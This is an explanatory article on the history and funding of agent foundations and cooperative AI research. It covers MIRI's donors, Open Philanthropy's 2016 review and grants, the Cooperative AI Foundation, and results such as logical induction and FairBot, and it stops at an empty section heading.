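# Who has hosted and funded agent foundations and cooperative AI research

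## The two lines of research and how their funding can be counted

Agent foundations is theoretical research on rational agency. It covers decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and agents that are part of the world they reason about. Cooperative AI is research on the ability of AI systems to find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with other AI systems and with people. The subjects overlap, and some theorems matter to both, but their employers and donors have become largely separate. Whether the donors caused that separation depends partly on how much they gave, and the amounts are hard to compare because funders attach very different conditions to them.

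### Unproved statements and repeated games

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research programme. The largest part covers four topics: world-models for an agent that is itself inside the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and ways to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. The paper compares the task with computer chess, where nobody could justify confidence in a practical shortcut until someone had described the game as a tree of moves to search. The paper's title is newer than the programme. A July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical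 research agenda overview* (2014) explains that the new title would help to distinguish this agenda from a second one. A search for "agent foundations" will therefore miss earlier funding for the same work.

The easiest example is logical uncertainty, the problem of what probability an agent should give to a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin toss but not about an unfinished calculation like this one, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

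*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Prices are good, roughly, if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from them. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion and proves that, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to price the statement "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. Its five authors, all at MIRI, called the result theoretically interesting but impractical, because the algorithm wastes computing resources, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run.

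*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of research that would help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, was at the University of Oxford. They were impressed by deep learning and wanted training environments in which programs could learn to cooperate and researchers could measure how well they did. They grouped the skills needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also asked for more work on mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

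The standard mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that ordinary learning programs usually defect even when the game is repeated, which lets players reward and punish each other. A naive learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats the other player's parameters θ₂ as fixed, so two naive learners playing each other learn to defect.

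Their alternative, LOLA, raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step that the other player is about to take. That step depends on θ₁, because the first player's behaviour determines which behaviour benefits the second. The update rule therefore has an extra term that favours behaviour that steers the other player's learning to the first player's benefit. Across 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners settled into something close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The simplest version makes the generous assumption that each learner can inspect the other's parameters, but the team also got cooperation in a grid-world game where a learner had to estimate the other's policy from its moves. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the tit-for-tat result surprised the researchers. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies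 the same idea to agents built on language models.

### Two programs that read each other's code

Now let the two players meet only once, so that neither can retaliate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
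| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose next that each player is a computer program that reads the other's source code before it moves. One simple program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 2 each. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own program. The cooperation is brittle, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both programs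 defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to wait for the other. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first. To see why they cooperate, let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's design, if P is provable then P is true, and that conditional can itself be proved from the code. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. A proof of P therefore exists, and each program finds it, cooperates and earns 2.

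FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that ordinary arithmetic is sound. But it gives up a point by cooperating with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues also built PrudentBot, which defects against that program and still cooperates with FairBot. Critch then proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length, as any real program would have to. Barasz and colleagues did not claim that intelligent agents would cooperate this way in practice, and they admit that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial condition.

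The case belongs to decision theory because FairBot outputs "cooperate" after the opponent has read its code, so the output cannot cause the opponent's choice. Causal decision theory, the rule of choosing acts by their effects, gives poor guidance here, and Critch concludes that it is not an adequate framework for such programs. Barasz and colleagues compare the game with Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the chooser will do. The case belongs just as clearly to cooperation research, because two parties with partly opposed interests reach an outcome better for both through commitments that each can verify. Making such commitments is one of the four skills that Dafoe and colleagues listed.

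The paper's origin also doesn't settle which line it belongs to. The project began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and the US National Science Foundation partly supported one author. More than a decade later, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper about multi-agent learning, rederived the FairBot result. Subject matter alone is therefore not enough to determine which line a grant funded.

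### Hosts and funders

Four kinds of organisation have housed this work. One is the independent institute, which employs its own researchers and sets its own agenda. MIRI is an example, and by its own account has changed its agenda several times. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches risks of extreme suffering and was called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020, is another.

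At university labs, by contrast, the university usually pays the professor, and outside grants pay for students and junior researchers. Vincent Conitzer leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Vincent Conitzer*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, he lists open-source game theory and decision theory among the lab's subjects. Jakob Foerster, who was first author on the LOLA paper, runs the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford.

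At a company lab, the employer pays for nearly everything. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, is the main company lab in cooperative AI. OpenAI hosted much of the work on LOLA.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a grantmaking charity announced in 2021, mostly pays other people to do research on cooperative AI. It also runs workshops and seminars.

A handful of funders support the hosts. The Swiss nonprofit that provided CAIF's money began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a large US grantmaker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) distributes donors' money, mostly in small grants to individuals and young projects.

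The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, of June 2026, names newer partners. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that backs unconventional research, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of research and development, and Google.org is Google's charitable arm.

### What a grant figure means

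General support is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work. A restricted grant pays only for a named project or line of work, and can be very specific. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists a £10,000 grant in 2023 for Akbir Khan, at University College London, to test and extend methods in the LOLA family.

An endowment commitment is a promise of capital that a charity can draw on over several years. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) describes the $15 million behind it as a "philanthropic commitment" and elsewhere refers to its endowment. *Cooperative AI Foundation*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls the same sum a grant. Whatever the $15 million is called, it is not the amount CAIF spent on research in its first year.

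Fiscal sponsorship can make it hard to tell who received a grant. A project without charitable status can take donations through a registered charity, its fiscal sponsor, which administers the money. A funder's database may then name the sponsor as the recipient, although the sponsor does none of the research. Funding for training can work in a similar way. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) explains in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* that it funds researchers on the PIBBSS Fellowship and the MATS Program, which other organisations run.

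Company salaries usually leave no public record. Five of the LOLA paper's six authors, for example, either worked at OpenAI or did the work there, and companies seldom publish what a research topic costs them in wages and computing.

Because of these differences, a restricted grant counts in full toward the line of research that its funder names, while general support gives only an upper bound on what a funder paid for any one line. Company salaries count as unknown, not as zero. CAIF's $500,000 grant to FOCAL therefore counts entirely toward cooperative AI, although its stated purpose is to lay "the foundations of decision and game theory" that would help machines to cooperate.

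Money that passes through two organisations counts once, so adding CERR's $15 million to the grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made out of it would be double counting. Counting only the grants on CAIF's own list would leave money out. When CAIF announced its $500,000 for FOCAL, it said CERR would provide another $3 million. CAIF's list shows only the $500,000, a seventh of the money announced for the lab. The published figures for a single grant can also differ. CAIF announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work in Foerster's lab, and its later list has £166,370 for what appears to be the same post.

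General support needs the most care. Suppose an institute receives a $1 million grant for general support and spends 40% of its budget on theory. Counting the whole grant as theory funding gives an upper bound of $1 million. If the grant is the institute's whole budget, $400,000 of it went to theory. But if a second donor also gives $1 million and the institute spends both grants in full, theory costs $800,000 and everything else costs $1.2 million. The first donor's money could then have paid for all of the theory or none of it, and the $400,000 figure assumes that each donor's money is spread evenly across the budget.

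Even a correct share would not measure influence. Without the grant, the institute might have closed its theory group, or it might have kept its theorists and not hired press officers. The accounts could look identical in either case. Restricted grants have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a grant for one project can free other money for another.

The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that, up to July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from SFF and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the LTFF. The total of about $16.3 million is a rough ceiling on what those three sources had paid for agent foundations at MIRI, because the institute also spent money on other research and on outreach.

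The public record therefore cannot be used to calculate a total for either line, or a reliable ratio between them. Estimates probably overstate funding for agent foundations, because they count general support at its upper limit, and understate funding for cooperative AI, because they omit company payrolls. Even complete accounts would not show what a given researcher would have worked on if a different funder had made the offer. The available evidence on that is indirect: the reasons funders gave, the conditions they attached, and whether the money came before or after the research.

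## MIRI's early donors and Open Philanthropy's review of its research, 2000–2017

MIRI did little of the research now called agent foundations in its first twelve years. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called Friendly AI, the problem of making such a machine safe for people. Most of the work was persuasion. According to Open Philanthropy, which studied the institute before making a grant in 2016, the staff spent several years writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference.

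### A few large donors and a conference

Much of what outsiders know about the institute's early funding comes from *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 by someone who had never donated to it. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and paid him a salary from 2006. Donations rose from 2006 as richer supporters arrived. In 2007 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Thiel and several others supplied most of the revenue, though the analyst had expected a broad base of small donors. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year of spending, and in 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803. The analyst decided to donate after reviewing the filings.

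In February 2011 the staff gave more recent figures to GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or 36% to 50%. Four salaries totalled $226,000, the largest being Yudkowsky's at $80,000, and a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. These figures do not separate research from outreach, so any estimate of the institute's spending on decision theory or logic at the time would be a guess.

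The Summit also paid for little research. The institute founded it in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and admission was free until 2008. After that, registration fees and sponsorship roughly kept pace with rising costs, and by 2010 the conference made a small surplus. Its main financial value was probably in introducing the institute to future donors.

MIRI typically appealed to smaller donors through matching drives, in which a few supporters pledged a sum to match new gifts dollar for dollar. Five sponsors pledged $100,000 for the 2010 drive, which MIRI called the Singularity Research Challenge. Muehlhauser (2012), then the executive director, announced $150,000 in matching money for the summer of 2012, to pay for research and the next Summit. Sponsors offered another $115,000 for a winter drive. These figures are the most that sponsors would match, not the amounts raised.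 Donors had given $93,000 with less than two weeks of the winter drive left, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

### The sale of the Summit and the turn to research

In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian training organisation, announced that it had bought the Summit. The two organisations' similar names had caused confusion, so the institute agreed to give up its own, and in January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its current name. In its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), MIRI told donors that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers and would not cover daily operations. The money was therefore restricted, though by the institute itself. The size of the fund is unclear.

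The sale helped to pay for the change of direction but probably did not cause it. Five months earlier, Muehlhauser had written that several research papers were in preparation and that Yudkowsky, after a long break from AI research, was planning a series on open problems in Friendly AI. The institute had also moved its training courses in rational thinking to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained the new plan to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). He argued that civilisation did not seem to be solving the problem on its own, so MIRI would hold research workshops, like the one that had produced the FairBot paper that April, to gather people who could map the theoretical problems. It would then find the money to pay them.

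Donors funded MIRI's work. In 2015 it had income of $1.6 million and spent $1.65 million, more than three times its spending at the time of the GiveWell interview.

### Five papers and twelve reviewers

Karnofsky had published a critique of the institute in 2012, and he and its staff argued in public for the next two years. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. MIRI had also influenced Open Philanthropy, which credits their early conversations as one reason it took up AI risk. Open Philanthropy now had to decide whether to fund a large expansion of MIRI's research, and it could find few people clearly qualified to judge that research, so Nick Beckstead, the programme officer in charge, organised a review.

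MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favored work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what another new employee would contribute. Leaving out older work also avoided a conflict of interest, since Paul Christiano, who would help judge the papers, had collaborated with MIRI, for example by co-writing the FairBot paper.

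*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about software that may rewrite itself only after proving that the new version is safe. For example, an operating system might have to prove that its new version will never overwrite a certain file. The new version will have to check proofs about its own successors, so the old version must trust proofs in the logic that it uses itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle, because a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. In Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, the program approves a chain of n successors by assuming that n extremely large infinite sets exist, and each generation uses up one of them. They built this into HOL, a system of higher-order logic in which a computer can check proofs.

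The other four items concerned logical uncertainty. Vadim Kosoy's unfinished *Optimal Predictors* deals, roughly, with how good a program's guesses can be when it has no time to compute the answer. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about making a program's probabilities consistent with one another before it knows which statements are true. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1, even if the program has not yet disproved either. No program can calculate probabilities that respect every such relation, so Garrabrant and his colleagues looked for a program whose estimates approach such probabilities as it gets more time.

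*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about learning from patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a 5 and a 3 equally likely at some distant position, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed. This kind of learning is hard because some computations take far longer than others, so the forecaster may wait indefinitely to find out whether a prediction was right. MIRI presented the last item, an unpublished result called logical induction, in person.

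MIRI would have chosen a slightly different list. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, that he counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. That left room in his top five for a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which concerns whether players who learn about each other can hold beliefs that allow for what the others will really do. He thought outside reviewers would like it better than anything they were sent. Without it, nothing under review dealt with strategic interaction between agents. The review therefore provides very little evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the part of agent foundations closest to cooperative AI.

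Four technical advisors took part: Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Christopher Olah of Google Brain; and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who was later connected with the Cooperative AI Foundation. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. *Proof-Producing Reflection* went to only one of them, because so few people had the background for it, and the other three papers went to two each. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, a difference Open Philanthropy does not explain. No outside reviewer saw the work on logical induction, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential for the time being. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard the presentation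 and reviewed it.

The outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound and new, and estimated how long a competent graduate student would need to do as well. The advisors considered whether the work advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more of it would make AI safer. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, partly through many conversations with MIRI's staff. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

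### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research a funder could support. The advisors mostly did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within the next 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.

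Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the reasons for this. One advisor expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so paradoxes about systems proving theorems about themselves would rarely matter. An advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper guarantees only what a system will do given enough time to think. A real system has to act after a limited time, when it could still be certain of something false without violating the guarantee.

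The reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' discussion by comparing all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought "unsupervised" was important because they would have expected considerably more from a supervised student.

*Inductive Coherence* fared poorly with the outside reviewers. One pointed out that its algorithm runs in double-exponential time, roughly meaning that each extra step of refinement squares the running time. The same reviewer saw no reason to care about the paper's particular choice of logical patterns. He or she wrote that the MIRI researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that this judgement came from a careless look at two or three other papers. Opinions of Kosoy's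 draft were very mixed. *Asymptotic Convergence* drew the harshest criticism. One reviewer found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm the main theorem, and another thought the setting too general to be useful.

*Proof-Producing Reflection* was the exception. Its outside reviewer called the result an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the two advisors who reviewed it still doubted its relevance. One considered it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but considered it less promising than usual.

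Not everyone agreed with the overall verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Some advisors believed versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued well. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative".

All four advisors had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about practical safety problems in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had already expressed interest in funding that kind of work. Agent foundations was therefore competing for money with a research programme that the advisors had helped to write. This is not a reason to dismiss their opinion, since it would have been hard to find better-qualified people without ties to either approach, and Christiano had ties to both.

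### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. He gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed its reviewer |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
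| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One doubted the proofs, one saw little new |

He was broadly right. He also foresaw the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications in the field. His two clearest misses were underestimating how well *Proof-Producing Reflection* would do and writing that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. After a reviewer questioned the latter's proofs, he conceded that they were "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications to show that the disputed steps held.

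MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If so, a poor review is weak evidence that MIRI had achieved little. For example, if a poor review has an 80% chance when MIRI has achieved little and a 70% chance when it has achieved a lot, a poor review shifts the odds by only 8 to 7. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and replied, in effect, that it knew of no better test beyond the long conversations it was already having. The reception of *Proof-Producing Reflection* counts somewhat against MIRI's claim, since an outsider admired the paper without a long briefing.

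Yudkowsky went further in an email he wrote before the reviews, arguing that progress in AI safety consists mainly of stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. He expected the techniques that eventually work to have simple cores, and thought a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would feel that anyone could have thought of them. He wrote that complicated proofs are a sign that MIRI is still "flailing around". If he is right, the research should not be judged by how long a graduate student would have needed to do it. But it would also be very hard to assess from outside, because reviewers would be unimpressed whether it succeeded or failed.

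In a conciliatory public response, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable, or at least as disagreements that would take a longer conversation to settle. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. MIRI found it interesting that the simplest method for respecting logic and the simplest method for learning patterns did not work together. The attempt to combine them had led to logical induction, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction.

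Soares disputed some technical points. One reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* did not use a standard method that averages the predictions of several forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. Soares answered that the paper's main example was designed specifically to make that method fail. When a fair coin in the example comes up heads, the method ends up assigning a probability close to 1 to an outcome that was a matter of chance. He also denied that MIRI expected future AI to work by proving theorems. He said logic was the best available tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would use a better one if it appeared.

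A more basic disagreement came up over an advisor's example of good research. Q-learning, a common method for training programs by trial and error, systematically overestimates the rewards to expect, and a later version called double Q-learning corrects the error. The advisor wanted more work like that. Soares replied that machine learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. He traced the disagreement to two questions, neither of which a review of five papers could have settled. Compared with the advisors, he thought it was much harder to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more likely that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

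His reply also helps explain why agent foundations developed at an independent institute. He wrote that MIRI's research problems are often "an awkward fit for academia", which he treated as part of the case for a research nonprofit. Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's distance from universities among its reservations. It noted that only one recently hired researcher at MIRI had much practical experience with machine learning, and believed that research on AI risk works best in close contact with the most advanced systems.

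### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, an award Good Ventures dates to August 2016. It declined to give about $1.5 million a year for two years, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. The larger grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it had several reasons for giving something. It thought it might have misjudged the research, which few other funders were likely to support. MIRI had been writing about how to give an AI system the right goals since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some reward. MIRI had also given early support to CFAR and SPARC, two organisations that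 Open Philanthropy now funded. MIRI's pessimism about AI safety added variety to the field, and its growth would draw in researchers who mostly would not have gone to a leading AI laboratory. A small part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy chose the exact amount to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. It expected to give similar sums to strong academic researchers, though it added that MIRI's research alone did not merit the comparison. Among its other reservations, it considered MIRI undiplomatic and believed this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

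MIRI expected to spend between $1.8 million and $2 million in 2016, so Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant was worth a quarter of that year's budget or slightly more. MIRI did not need the grant to survive, since it had about $2.5 million in reserve, expected at least $1.6 million from other donors that year, and had just received $300,000 from one of them, Blake Borgeson. MIRI announced that the money would support both agent foundations and the machine learning agenda it had introduced in May 2016. The grant was formally general support, so $500,000 is an upper limit on what Open Philanthropy paid for agent foundations that year. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons suggest that it deliberately funded relatively little of that research.

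Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more fully after two years. To renew its support, it would want to see a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. These terms could have pushed MIRI toward machine learning, but MIRI had announced that agenda before the award, and the larger grant that followed was again for general support, which left the choice of research to MIRI.

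### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

In October 2017, a year earlier than planned, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous grant and only a sixth less than the annual sum it had declined to give in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. It said the field generally regarded this person as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

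Logical induction combines the aims of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* by treating probabilities as market prices. Suppose two statements cannot both be true, and the market prices them at 60 and 50 cents. A trader who sells one share in each collects $1.10 and pays out at most $1, so the trader is sure to make at least 10 cents. Or suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for "this digit of π is a 7", although only one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells a share on every digit collects 15 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. If either kind of mispricing continued forever, some trader's profits would grow without limit, which logical induction rules out. The prices must therefore respect logical relations and follow statistical patterns, often long before anyone has a proof.

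Christiano and Dewey had already reviewed the result in 2016, when Open Philanthropy said it would remain very uncertain about the result's quality until MIRI wrote it up. By 2017 the paper was public and an admired outsider had praised it. One enthusiastic review is weak evidence against so many unimpressed ones, especially when Open Philanthropy had been hoping to find an enthusiast. It is better evidence for the limited conclusion Open Philanthropy drew from it, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone, and that MIRI's history and shared values were part of the case.

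Another part of the explanation is that in 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety, and it worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had several other grantees in the field, so the same amount would attract less attention.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's work was valuable, given the balance of its advisors' opinions and arguments. The new review did not answer the objection that real systems have to act after a limited time, because logical induction's guarantees also hold only in the long run. Even so, Open Philanthropy made further grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020.

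## MIRI's income grows while its research moves elsewhere, 2017–2021

MIRI was already moving much of its effort to other research when Open Philanthropy rewarded it for logical induction in October 2017. That April, MIRI had reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded. In December, MIRI told donors in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it was exploring new directions while continuing to work on agent foundations.

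### A programme for engineers

MIRI gave a fuller description a year later in *2018 Update*, where Soares (2018) credited the ideas to Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. This can work without anyone understanding the result. MIRI wanted a different general method whose products people could understand and direct from the start. It also wanted to test its intuitions by building software, and to rebuild that software quickly when the intuitions turned out wrong. Soares did not expect any of this to compete with ordinary machine learning, and he guessed that most outsiders would see it as academic work with no practical use.

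The new programme could take on more people than the old one. Agent foundations had needed unusual mathematicians whose taste in research closely matched MIRI's. The new work called for good programmers, who did not need a doctorate or research experience. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. According to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, he was paid $428,513 in 2019, almost three times Yudkowsky's $147,697.

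It seems best to count the new work separately from agent foundations, because MIRI treated the two as separate programmes and writing software to test ideas differs from theoretical research on rational agency. Soares, however, called the new work "quite contiguous" with the older research and thought it approached the same confusions from new angles. While working on it, he found a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how a system can trust the successors it builds.

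### Keeping the results private

MIRI also decided in 2018 to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One of Soares's reasons was that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop machine learning systems that recognise cats in photographs, though it looks no more relevant to that task than interval arithmetic does. MIRI should publish its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic,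 but publishing them might speed up dangerous AI if they were like probability theory. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a discovery would be.

He also reported that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea without first considering how it might be misused. He doubted that outsiders were missing much, because machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

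Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get criticism from visitors, and to work with outsiders interested in the same problems. Donors would also have less to judge MIRI by. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money had become less of a constraint. General support had made MIRI less dependent on persuading anyone that its latest results were good, so its rising income helps to explain the secrecy, though there is no sign that any donor asked for it.

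Along with the policy, MIRI stepped back from building a wider research community. Soares thought that enough people were already trying to interest the machine learning field in safety, and that MIRI should work directly on the technical problems. Two years later, Dafoe and colleagues set out to build such a community around cooperative AI.

### The 2020 verdict

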